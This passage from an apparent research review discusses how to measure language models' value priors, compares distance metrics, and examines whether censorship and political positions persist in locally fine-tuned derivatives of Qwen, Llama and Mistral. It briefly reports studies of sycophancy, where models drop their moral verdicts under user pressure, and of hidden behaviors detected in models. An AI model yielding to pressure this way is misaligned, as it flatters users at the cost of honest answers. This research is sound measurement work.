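DEFF = 1 + ρ(R − 1),

where R is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between repeated answers to one question. Dividing the number of answers by DEFF gives the effective sample size. The median ρ in GYROval was 0.985, so DEFF is 29.6 and the 6,750 answers are worth about 228 independent ones. Didenko and colleagues avoided the error by averaging the runs first and treating each question as one observation.

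By the same arithmetic, asking each question 30 times instead of once reduced the standard error by less than 1%. If ρ were 0.5, as it might be at a higher temperature, the reduction would be 28%. Adding more questions reduces the standard error much more. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% probability typically takes about 1,000 questions. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so about 90 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. The Political Compass and the Portrait Values Questionnaire both have fewer than 90.

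### Option order and memorised questions

A researcher with a fixed budget would usually do better to reverse the options than to repeat the question. Models favor some options partly because of their labels, not just their positions. In an experiment that Didenko and colleagues cite, the old LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of 1,000 balanced questions and D for 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often. Moving the labels around changed little, but removing them made the choices much more even. With two options, a researcher can control for both preferences by keeping the labels A and B in place and swapping the texts.

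Value questions have no right answers, so accuracy can't reveal whether option order affects a model's answers. A researcher can instead report how often the model chooses the option listed first across both orders, and how often its chosen action changes when the options swap places. Both figures are necessary because opposite order effects can cancel out in the first. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both orders. It chooses the option listed first both times on 10 questions, the option listed second both times on another 10, and the same action both times on the other 80. It has chosen the option listed first half the time, but its chosen action depended on the order for 20% of the questions.

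In GYROval, the second option is longer on average than the first (73 characters against 68) and contains nearly twice as many hedging words. It is also usually the option that counts as secular or emancipative. A model that tends to choose cautious wording would therefore get a higher score, even if the texts were swapped. Fixing this requires rewriting the options so that length and hedging don't correlate with the value.

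Well-known questionnaires have the opposite problem, because they may appear many times in a model's training data. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining data includes the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory, a personality test. A model that recognises a questionnaire might reproduce the answers that textbooks describe as typical, or give the answers that sound best. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because researchers have used the World Values Survey so often that its questions and results are probably both in training data. The European Social Survey is also public, so this choice reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

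New questions avoid memorisation but lose the connection to the original survey. Nguyen and Ahmad found that restoring the official wording of their least stable question reduced its noise-to-signal ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. A practical compromise is to use both. If Llama gives similar answers to the official question and several new versions, memorisation is unlikely to explain its answers. If only the official wording produces the expected result, there is reason to suspect memorisation.

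### The distance between a model and a country

Probably the most common claim is that a model's values are close to those of a particular country, often the United States. Testing this requires a measure of distance, and researchers have not settled on one. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies. The 16 that compare models with human data use eight kinds of measure between them.

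The mean squared difference compares averages. After rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1, the researcher calculates

MSD = (1/J) Σ_j (m̄_j − h̄_j)²,

where m̄_j and h̄_j are the model's and the population's average answers to question j and J is the number of questions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions of answers. For one question it is

KL = Σ_k h_k ln(h_k / m_k),

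where h_k is the share of people who choose option k and m_k is the model's probability of choosing it. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The two measures can rank models differently. In this invented example, a population is deeply divided on whether the government should reduce income differences.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 3.0 |
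| Model A | 5% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Model B | 50% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 2.6 |

Model A has the same average as the population, so its MSD is 0. Model B's MSD is (0.4/4)² = 0.01, so Model A is closer by this measure. But Model A usually gives an answer that only a tenth of the population would give. Its KL divergence is 1.40 and Model B's is 0.03, so Model B is much closer by KL divergence. Some researchers swap the model and the population when they calculate KL, which here gives 1.29 for Model A and 0.03 for Model B.

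Both rankings are valid. A company that simulates opinion polls needs a model that matches the distribution of answers, so it should prefer Model B. Matching the distribution is a stranger goal for a chatbot, because one that matched it perfectly would give different users strongly opposed answers at random.

KL also becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give, so researchers often add a small probability to every option, and the result depends on how much they add. KL ignores the order of the options too, so confusing 5 with 4 counts as much as confusing 5 with 1. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account by adding up the differences between the cumulative shares. In the example, it is 1.30 for Model A and 0.40 for Model B.

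Libovický found a similar reversal in real data. He gave 143 World Values Survey questions, in English, German and Czech, to four small models from 2023 and 2024, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. When the models reasoned before answering and he sampled their answers, Llama 3's answers were closer than EuroLLM's to those of Americans by MSD (0.059 against 0.125) but further away by KL (1.47 against 0.97).

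The correlation between the two measures was 0.465 across all models, languages and countries. For individual models, it ranged from 0.276 for Llama 3 to 0.832 for Mistral. Libovický calls the relationship weak, which fits Llama 3 better than the whole sample, where the correlation between rankings was 0.717. Still, if a study reports only one measure, the model it names as closest could easily not be the closest by the other.

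How researchers collect the answers matters at least as much. With reasoning and sampled answers, Mistral's MSD from the United States was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. When the software always picked the most probable token, the MSD was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Libovický concludes that studies that always pick the most probable token may underestimate how similar models are to people.

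That may be right, but averaging sampled answers can also produce a good score by chance, because random answers average out near the middle of the scale, where many national averages also lie. If a country's averages on three questions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a model that answers at random and averages 0.5 on each has an MSD of only 0.027. Mistral's 0.022 may reflect real agreement, but readers can't judge that unless the study also reports a random model's score.

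Models that tend to choose the middle of the scale have a similar advantage. Wightman and colleagues describe this tendency in two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which also had the highest average agreement with Europeans. They calculated how a model that always chose the midpoint would score and concluded that extreme answering did not explain their main findings about countries and social groups. Extreme answering could still explain part of the difference between the models.

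### Answers that match separately but not together

A model can match a population on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Suppose half of a country thinks that religion should have more influence and that mothers of young children should stay at home, while the other half rejects both. A model that agrees with each statement half the time, independently, has an MSD and a KL divergence of zero. But half of its simulated respondents would hold exactly one of these views, which nobody in the country does.

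Libovický proposes the self-correlation distance to detect this. He calculates the correlation between every pair of questions across people, then across separate conversations with a model, and measures the difference between the two tables of correlations. The measure is based on the Frobenius norm,

√(Σ_ij (r_ij,model − r_ij,human)²),

where r_ij is the correlation between questions i and j. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart on this measure, while models were roughly 1.1 to 2.1 away from people. Mistral had the best match on individual answers but a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are, especially on social and political attitudes. Llama 3 matched the individual answers less well but had a smaller self-correlation distance of 1.29.

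These results are a good reason not to substitute sampled conversations for a survey sample. They are weaker evidence that the models have rigid value systems, because Libovický asked the whole questionnaire in one conversation, which itself produces correlations. Random noise also increases the distance. A correlation estimated from 200 conversations has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the smallest human sample (1,200 people).

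### How much a country explains

Even a good distance measure compares a model with a national average, and people within a country disagree. Wightman and colleagues calculated each model's agreement with 50,116 individual respondents in 30 countries. For a question with R options, agreement is

A = 1 − |a_person − a_model| / R,

and a respondent's score is the average over the questions. They asked the ten models in English only and used each model's most common answer from 20 runs.

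On average, Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least. The gap between them, 0.09, was larger than the gap within any one social category. Protestants and Muslims were 0.051 apart, people with the most and least comfortable household incomes 0.039, and women and men about 0.01. Reweighting the national samples to have similar ages, incomes, education and other characteristics barely changed the differences between countries.

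The respondent's country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual agreement for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. Fifteen social characteristics together explained a similar amount or less. Country and these characteristics combined explained from 27.8% of the variation for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

So at least 72% of the variation remains after accounting for country. For Claude Opus 4.6, the national averages have a standard deviation of 0.032, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 among people in the same country. If we pick one person at random from each of two countries whose averages are 0.032 apart, and scores are roughly normal, the person from the country closer to Claude will agree with it less than the other person about a third of the time.

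Some of the unexplained variation is noise in people's answers, so country may explain a larger share of the variation in their stable views. How much country explains also depends on the questions. On the 21 Portrait Values Questionnaire items, it explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to social characteristics. A claim that a model is close to Sweden might therefore hold for questions about policy and institutions but be little guide to abstract values such as security or tradition.

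Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, examined whether a model reproduces the differences between countries when it answers in their languages. They asked GPT-4o mini to rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 to 10, in every language the surveys had used in each country. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. If a country had several survey languages, they weighted each language by its number of interviews.

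Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries tended to be closer to other countries in GPT-4o mini's answers than in the surveys. Distances within each of the two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model strongly condemned acts such as taking bribes and cheating on taxes in almost every language, so most national differences on these topics disappeared. But its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

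This is reasonable evidence that asking in more languages doesn't by itself reproduce the world's moral diversity, at least for GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. But the method hides some differences between countries. If two countries conducted all their interviews in Spanish with the same wording, the model receives identical prompts for both and can't distinguish them. Naming the country in the prompt would solve this, but the result would then measure what the model has learned about each country rather than the model's value prior.

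Vicario and colleagues report both the correlation between the model's answers and a country's averages and the typical difference between them. Reporting both is a good choice because correlation ignores the overall level. A model that rated every act two points more justifiable than the population did would still have a correlation of 1. Correlations can also be high for every country because nearly everyone condemns bribery more than divorce. Subtracting each question's international average before computing the correlation would show whether the model matches how a country differs from others.

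### Making models and people sort the same statements

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, avoid several of these problems with Q-sorting. A respondent sorts 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). The columns have fixed sizes of 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8, so nobody can rate everything highly or put everything in the middle. Models rank all 140 statements, and a program divides the ranking into the same columns.

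Like centring, fixed columns remove a uniform tendency to give high ratings. They also remove differences in how widely respondents spread their answers. Every sort has an average of 0 and a sum of squares of 640, so for two sorts s and t with correlation r,

Σ_i (s_i − t_i)² = 1,280(1 − r).

Squared distance and correlation therefore always rank models in the same order, unlike MSD and KL in the earlier example. The drawback, as with centred scores, is that a sort measures only priorities.

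Zheng and colleagues also gave the same task to 35 people living in 22 countries. The participants' sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. The sample is too small to serve as a norm group for any country, though a sample of this size can reveal shared viewpoints.

Twelve models each completed 20 sorts. The researchers correlated each model's average priorities with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. The median was 0.14 and the maximum 0.33. A random sort would reach about 0.07 on average and exceed 0.18 about one time in 20, so many of the models barely did better than chance. They may have very different priorities from the participants, or they may be bad at ranking 140 statements in one reply.

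The stability results give some support to the second explanation. Two runs of GPT-5.1 with the same prompt correlated at only about 0.48. At that level, averages of three runs should correlate at about 0.74, but when Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt, the averages correlated at 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Two smaller Qwen3 models produced the same sort every time, which could reflect firm priorities or a tendency to leave the statements in a fixed order.

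The researchers' main measure compares the structure of people's priorities with one they derive from the variation between a model's runs. This seems less useful than the simple correlations, because repeated runs of GPT-5.1 are not equivalent to responses from different people, and a model that always gives the same sort has no variation to analyse.

Fixed columns are still a promising way to compare Llama with a derivative, especially if the task is made easier. A researcher could shuffle the statements, have the model choose the most and least important from sets of four or five, and build the full ranking from those choices. The published version is in English, so an Indonesian version would need careful translation, ideally by a team using the TRAPD method.

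### The minimum a comparison should report

Much of what readers need in order to judge a comparison is information that the researcher already has. A study that compares models or languages should publish at least:

- the claim or decision that the scores should support, the exact version of each model, and whether it is a base model or an assistant;
- every prompt and question in every language, with who translated them and how;
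- the number of questions for each construct, the number of wordings and runs, and standard errors that treat the question as the unit of analysis;
- results with the options in both orders, and separate averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions;
- the share of missing answers for each model and language or, when reading probabilities directly, the total probability of the listed options;
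- the change in each question's answer between models or languages, so that others can look for differential item functioning;
- for any claim about closeness to a country, the human survey and its year, the distances between some real countries on the same questions, the scores of a random model and one that always picks the midpoint, and at least two distance measures, one of which uses the whole distribution of answers.

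## Whether priors survive in locally fine-tuned models already released

A comparison that reports everything on that list still doesn't show how strongly Llama's priors persist in a Jakarta ministry's Indonesian chatbot. To measure that, a researcher needs scores for the original model, the fine-tuned model and some local reference, and a rule for combining them.

### Persistence as the share of a gap

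Let B be the original model's average score on a construct, D the derivative's and L the local reference's. Persistence is the share of the gap between the original and the reference that remains in the derivative:

persistence = (D − L) / (B − L).

Suppose Llama averages 2.0 on the income question in Indonesian, the derivative averages 2.3 and the Indonesian public averages 2.8. The gap with the public has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.5, so persistence is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. A value of 1 means local training left the average unchanged, and 0 means the derivative has reached the reference. Persistence is above 1 if the derivative has moved away from the reference, and negative if it has moved past it.

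The reference can be a survey of the public, which shows whether the derivative has moved towards Indonesians' opinions, or a model that local developers trained from scratch, which shows whether the derivative answers as if it had not been built on a foreign model.

The calculation requires that B come from the exact release the developer started from, and that both models answer the same questions in the same language. Using the average of several Llama models for B would mix differences between Llama versions with the effect of Indonesian training.

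Persistence is also unreliable when the original gap is small. If the three scores have independent standard errors s_B, s_D and s_L, then for a persistence of p the standard error is roughly

√(s_D² + p² s_B² + (1 − p)² s_L²) / |B − L|.

If p is 0.5 and each of the three scores has an error of 0.05, the error in p is 0.08 for a gap of 0.8. For a gap of 0.1, it is 0.61, which makes the estimate useless.

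Matched pairs don't remove every translation problem either. Suppose an oddly translated phrase raises both models' answers by 0.4 and leaves the public's unchanged. Llama then scores 2.4 and the derivative 2.7. The difference between them is still 0.3, but persistence falls from 0.63 to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Researchers should therefore report the plain change, D − B, next to persistence.

Averages can hide gaps as well. If the original is 0.5 above the reference on one question and 0.5 below it on another, B − L is zero and persistence is undefined. With the answers to each question j, a researcher can calculate a slope instead,

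Σ_j (D_j − L_j)(B_j − L_j) / Σ_j (B_j − L_j)².

If the fine-tuned model is 0.2 above on the first question and 0.2 below on the second, the slope is 0.4, which is correct, because 40% of each gap remains.

### Four Japanese models built on Qwen

In the best-known test of persistence in released models, Ito and Takaguchi measured how often models avoid questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Chinese rules from February 2024 require a public chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. That August, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and Fudan University published 2,100 practice questions for such tests. Ito and Takaguchi used 300 of them, 100 each on overthrowing the government, harming national security or China's image, and splitting the country.

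They asked 25 models each question once in simplified Chinese, with an instruction to answer in Chinese and a limit of 100 tokens. A program then searched the 7,500 replies for phrases such as "I cannot answer", which counted as a refusal, and "As an AI language model", which counted as a reservation. The table groups their results by family.

| Models | Number | Average share refused or reserved | Range |
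|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9 | 54.2% | 29.7–67.0% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 50.0% | 34.3–65.7% |
| Aquila | 2 | 28.0% | 17.7–38.3% |
| Baichuan | 4 | 12.1% | 0–34.7% |
| All Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% | 0–67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0–35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0–21.3% |

With the Chinese average as B and the Llama average as L, persistence is (11.7 − 5.8)/(40.7 − 5.8), or about 0.17. The four Japanese-trained derivatives vary widely around this average. Two never refused or hedged, a third did so 11% of the time and the fourth 35.7%, which gives individual figures of −0.17, −0.17, 0.15 and 0.86. Although the average suggests that Japanese training removes five-sixths of the restrictions, a company that chose the fourth model would have kept most of them.

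Even the 0.86 is uncertain, because the derivatives are not compared with their own parent models. Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four derivatives, so readers can't look up their parents. All four descend from Qwen, which refused more than the other Chinese models. Using the Qwen average as B lowers the figures to 0.12 overall and 0.62 for the most affected derivative. That derivative's persistence is 0.51 if its parent was Qwen 14B and 0.77 if it was Qwen2.5 32B.

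The reference is a problem too, since Llama is not Japanese and one model accounts for nearly all of its 5.8% avoidance rate. Llama 2 13B avoided 21.3% of the questions, while the other three averaged 0.5%. Without Llama 2 13B, average persistence rises from 0.17 to 0.28. The Baichuan models avoided questions about as rarely as the Japanese derivatives, although no Japanese developer was involved, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that local training removed anything.

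### What a refusal rate can and can't show

A refusal alone doesn't show which values a model holds. American safety training and Chinese political rules can both produce "I cannot answer", and counting that phrase doesn't distinguish between them. Many of the 300 questions ask for help with something any cautious assistant might decline, such as using false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B declined one of them, saying it could not distort historical facts.

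The keyword search also misses answers that take the official line without refusing. One answer from the derivative with an 11% rate called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and one from the derivative with a 35.7% rate called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither answer, as Ito and Takaguchi quote it, contains any of the listed phrases, although both are better evidence of an inherited political position than a refusal. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual replies, and confirmed that the two derivatives with zero rates had lost much of the inherited position.

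They could not say why those two differed from the others, since all four had continued pretraining on Japanese text. Some developers may have started from Qwen's base models and others from its chat models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives this some support. The study trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the Instruct version's internal activations on harmless prompts. The two models then matched on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on topics that are politically sensitive in China. A Llama 2 pair showed no such difference after the same procedure. Alibaba's post-training therefore seems to treat these topics specially, and a developer who starts from the base model would not inherit that treatment.

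Refusal rates vary widely even among one developer's chat models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 China-sensitive prompts. Those prompts differ from Ito and Takaguchi's, so the rates aren't comparable, but a family average is a poor substitute for data on a derivative's actual parent. The numerical precision of the stored copy can also affect refusals. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), a retrained derivative of DeepSeek-R1 refused ten groups of topics in an 8-bit copy and none at full precision.

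### Taiwan in two scripts

A derivative model can stop refusing and still keep its parent's position. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared heavily compressed copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a publicly shared version that no longer refuses. Each model judged 16 pairs of opposing statements on Taiwan's sovereignty and three on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Every statement was presented in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The Simplified text was converted character by character from the Traditional, so the wording was the same in both scripts.

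The score for each pair is the probability of a yes answer to the statement that fits Taiwan's constitutional position, or the documented record of 1989, minus the probability of a yes answer to the Chinese government's version. Scores run from −1 to +1, and the subtraction largely cancels any general tendency to answer yes. The last column of the table gives persistence with +1 as the reference.

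| Topic and script | Original | Version that doesn't refuse | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty, Traditional | −0.07 | +0.20 | 0.75 |
| Sovereignty, Simplified | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Sovereignty, English | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1989, Traditional | +0.09 | +0.52 | 0.53 |
| 1989, Simplified | −0.01 | +0.42 | 0.57 |
| 1989, English | +0.06 | +0.67 | 0.35 |

When Ko asked open questions about 1989, the original model refused 23 of 27 times and the other version never did. So persistence on 1989 is zero when measured by refusals, but between 0.35 and 0.57 when measured by positions. It is higher still on sovereignty, where the version that never refused still answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English.

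These figures depend on using +1 as the reference, a score that would mean always affirming one side and rejecting the other. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did not survey the Taiwanese public, and a lower reference would somewhat reduce the figures for persistence. Only three pairs concern 1989, so those rows are rough. The derivative tested was also not a local fine-tune. The result shows that refusals and positions do not always change together, so one is not a reliable measure of the other.

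The gap between the two scripts was 0.29 in the original and 0.35 in the other version. Both models scored above 0.9 in every script on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so poor reading of Simplified characters can't explain the gap. It also appears in an American model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, whose probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. A Taiwanese developer who adapts an American model could therefore still find the Chinese government's position in its answers when users type in Simplified characters.

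Persistence can therefore differ by language for the same derivative. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, an earlier study of 17 models, Ko (2026) reported that DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English. If a derivative of that model passed five in both languages and the reference score were ten, persistence would be 1 in Chinese and 0.56 in English.

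### Indian models and their parents

For values in the broader sense, the most useful matched pairs come from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained or fine-tuned for India and six global ones. The study included the models that four of the Indian ones were built from: Llama 2 for Gajendra and Airavata, Gemma for Aryabhatta, and Mistral 3.1 for Sarvam-M. The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of every model.

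The opinion test used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ. Agarwal and colleagues read the probabilities of the options, averaged over up to 24 orders, and calculated

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity of India to the US).

Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares whole distributions of answers. The Indian public would score +1 and the American public −1. Sarvam-M scored −0.22, further towards the United States than its parent, Mistral. Every global model in the test leaned towards the United States, so Mistral's score must lie between −0.22 and 0. With India as the reference, Sarvam-M's persistence is therefore between 1 and 1.22. Mistral was also closer to India than Sarvam-M was on the World Values Survey's cultural map. By both measures, adapting the model for India moved it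 slightly away from Indian opinion.

The size of the American lean may depend partly on how chat models answer. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, Sarvam-M gave 98% of its probability to "very bad". That answer was chosen by 63% of Americans but only 17% of Indians, whose answers were spread over all the options. A model that nearly always gives a single answer is unlikely to match a divided public, whatever its politics. This doesn't explain why Sarvam-M leaned further than Mistral, unless local training also made its answers more concentrated.

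The other three derivatives scored close to zero before the researchers adjusted for how much the two publics differ, while their parents leaned American. The near-zero scores could reflect partial success or random answers, which would be about equally far from both countries. There is some reason to suspect random answers from Gajendra, because its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Indian customs fell to 45% from Llama 2's 57%, and it lost ten points on American customs as well. Airavata lost five points on the Indian questions and Sarvam-M two, while Aryabhatta gained three. Asking the opinion questions in Hindi made Aryabhatta and Gajendra lean towards India, but only by 7% and 4% of the possible range.

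Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, also found that local models can be weak on local knowledge. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Two of the models, Typhoon from the Thai company SCBX and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, were derivatives of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 73% and Typhoon about 46%. The Nordic model did far worse on questions about Norwegian society than GPT-4o, Mistral or Qwen. Korea's HyperClovaX, which is not a derivative, trailed GPT-4o by 16 points in Korean, and only Qwen came first in its home language.

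Those gaps reflect size as much as origin, since the models that beat the two derivatives are many times larger. The questions test only knowledge. The assessment is therefore good evidence that a national model does not necessarily know its country best, but it is not evidence about whose values the model has.

### Chatbots questioned in local languages

Other audits put political questions to released models. Colville and colleagues asked a Japanese model from the company Abeja, built on Qwen2.5, about human rights in Xinjiang. It eventually replied in Chinese, and one answer described the model as an Alibaba Cloud product inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Its answer about the disputed Senkaku Islands acknowledged Japanese control when the question used only the Japanese name, but called them Chinese territory since ancient times when the researchers added the Chinese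 name, Diaoyu.

NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3 for Muslim users, shows that persistence can depend on the topic. In Malay and Indonesian, it described China's international reputation only in positive terms. When asked in those languages about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on LGBT rights, it urged people to "turn towards Allah", while in English it emphasised the LGBT community's suffering. The answers on LGBT rights presumably reflect local adaptation, while those on China reflect the parent model. A single persistence score for NurAI would hide this difference between topics.

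Local training can also add a slant that the parent model didn't have. Sunflower, which the Ugandan government launched with the non-profit Sunbird AI, is derived from Qwen3. When the China Media Project questioned it in Luganda, its answers were balanced on Taiwan's history but described China as a democracy and denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. Asked why Ugandan members of parliament earn so much, Sunflower answered that they work hard and that the pay attracts talent, while Qwen readily mentions that their pay is controversial.

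The audits are small qualitative tests. Each question was asked only about three times and was chosen because it was likely to be revealing. The audits also rarely include the parent model's answers in the same language. For example, Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, but without its answers in Japanese it is hard to say how much Abeja's training changed. The audits show that official Chinese positions can survive local adaptation, but they don't measure how often this happens.

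Priors do not always survive. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes how the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, a method called distillation. The new model generated a statement that evidence shows China held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Yet Ko's study of 17 models cites earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1's restrictions did carry over to models distilled from it. The difference could easily be due to the examples a developer selects for distillation.

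### Does the base model settle the matter?

Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that priors largely survive local fine-tuning. On this account, pretraining fixes a model's knowledge, "cultural defaults" and distribution of opinions, and fine-tuning mostly changes style and format. A fine-tuned model's national label would therefore reveal little about its knowledge or values.

A derivative normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Câmara measured how Qwen2.5's tokenizer handles 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that it needs 1.92 times as many tokens in Indonesian as in English, and 5.15 times as many in Hindi. These counts don't measure a model's opinions. For cultural defaults, Câmara relies on earlier studies of whose opinions released models reflect, and those studies don't follow any model through local training.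 Câmara declares a conflict of interest, having founded a company that is developing a competing kind of model.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides evidence that models from one base can diverge. Huang and Cai studied 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They gave each model short accounts of moral situations, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. They inserted a first verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model abandoned that verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

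In most lines, models gave way to the user before any post-training, and post-training typically changed the average amount by only about 11 percentage points. This fits Câmara's argument, but the base model helped little in predicting the particular accounts on which a released model gave way. Huang and Cai tried to predict these from each released model's relatives, after allowing for how those relatives answer without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, an assistant built from Llama 3.1, the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. A sibling that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. Across the six released models in this comparison, the base removed at most 15%.

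The 85% is unsurprising, because a late checkpoint of the same model is bound to predict well. The low figures for the sibling and the base are more informative, because they show how little of the pattern comes from shared pretraining. Lighter training may leave more of the base model's pattern intact. Where developers had skipped supervised fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning, the base predicted between 33% and 94% of the pattern.

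Huang and Cai measured how models yield to pressure, not which values they hold, and none of their models was adapted for a particular country. If value priors behave like responses to pressure, two companies that fine-tune the same Llama model could produce models with similar average scores but different answers to many questions. The slope over questions would show this difference, but the ratio of averages would not. The four Japanese derivatives suggest that even the averages can diverge, so an audit of one Qwen derivative is weak evidence about another.

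## What changes when a model is trained on local values

Companies rarely publish what text they trained a derivative model on, so someone who finds that it differs from Llama usually can't tell which text caused the difference. In an experiment, researchers choose the text themselves and can train a second copy of the same model on something else for comparison. Several teams have now trained models on survey answers this way. A few hundred examples are enough to change how a model answers, but the change could mean that its value prior has shifted or just that it has learned how to answer the survey.

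### From survey answers to training examples

The usual method comes from *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024). It takes 50 World Values Survey questions on seven topics and rewrites each in the form "Do you agree with …?" The target answer is the country's average answer, except that Arabic and Spanish each use the average of two countries (Jordan and Iraq for Arabic, Mexico and Argentina for Spanish). For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, the target is "strongly agree" in the Arabic data and "disagree" in the American data.

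Training on 50 examples alone gave inconsistent results, so Li and colleagues expanded the set to 500. GPT-4 rephrased each question, software discarded versions whose meaning seemed too different, and GPT-4 then swapped in synonyms. This produced five sentence patterns per question and two versions of each pattern, all with the original question's answer attached. The rewording sometimes changed the meaning, as when a question about making one's parents proud became one about bringing "vanity" to them. Fifty people with good English rated the similarity of sampled pairs at 4.6 out of 5 on average, so most of the rewording is probably harmless. But the 500 examples still contain only 50 answers from each culture.

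Fine-tuning on a single target answer y to each question x reduces the loss −ln p(y | x). This loss reaches zero only when the model gives y a probability of 1, so the model is trained towards one answer even when people disagree. If the target is the average of a divided country's answers, the model can learn to give an answer that hardly anyone chose. Training on the whole distribution of answers avoids this. If h_k is the share of people who choose option k and p_k is the probability the model gives that option, the loss −Σ_k h_k ln p_k is lowest when p_k = h_k for every option.

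Researchers usually store the change in a LoRA adapter, which adds a small correction to the model's frozen weights. A rank-8 adapter can change a layer's output in only eight directions, but the correction applies to every text the model processes, not just survey questions. An adapter trained on answers about family duty can therefore also change answers about taxes, even if views on the two aren't correlated in the country concerned.

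### Four things that can change

| What may improve | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Answers to the trained questions | Ask them again, reworded or with the options in a different order |
| Answers to untrained questions | Ask survey questions on subjects that the training left out |
| Relations among answers | Compare correlations between questions, or differences between social groups, with those in the survey |
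| Open-ended conduct | Ask for advice or a decision in a concrete situation and assess the reply |

Training a model on local values can improve its answers to the trained questions, its answers to new questions, or its behaviour in context, and it can improve any one of these without the others. Better answers to the trained questions show little more than that the training worked, since the model may have memorised them. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, a 2025 study, takes a sensible approach to separating these outcomes. It trains models on descriptions of Schwartz's ten values, tests them on survey questions left out of the training, and then uses separate benchmarks to test their behaviour in context.

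Li and colleagues mostly tested how their models behaved on tasks such as detecting offensive language, where their fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 scored 8.1% higher than the original. They also asked 65 open-ended questions and had Gemini Pro judge the replies. The fine-tuned model did better for eight of the nine cultures, by the widest margin for Korean, although the Korean version had shown no obvious improvement at the detection tasks. The judge may simply have favoured direct answers. GPT-3.5 often discussed several perspectives without taking a position, while the fine-tuned versions usually gave a clear opinion.

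### Sports teams and political opinions

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether training a model on a region's sports preferences also shifts its politics toward that region's. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the first copy to move left and the second to move right, since the coasts are more liberal than the South.

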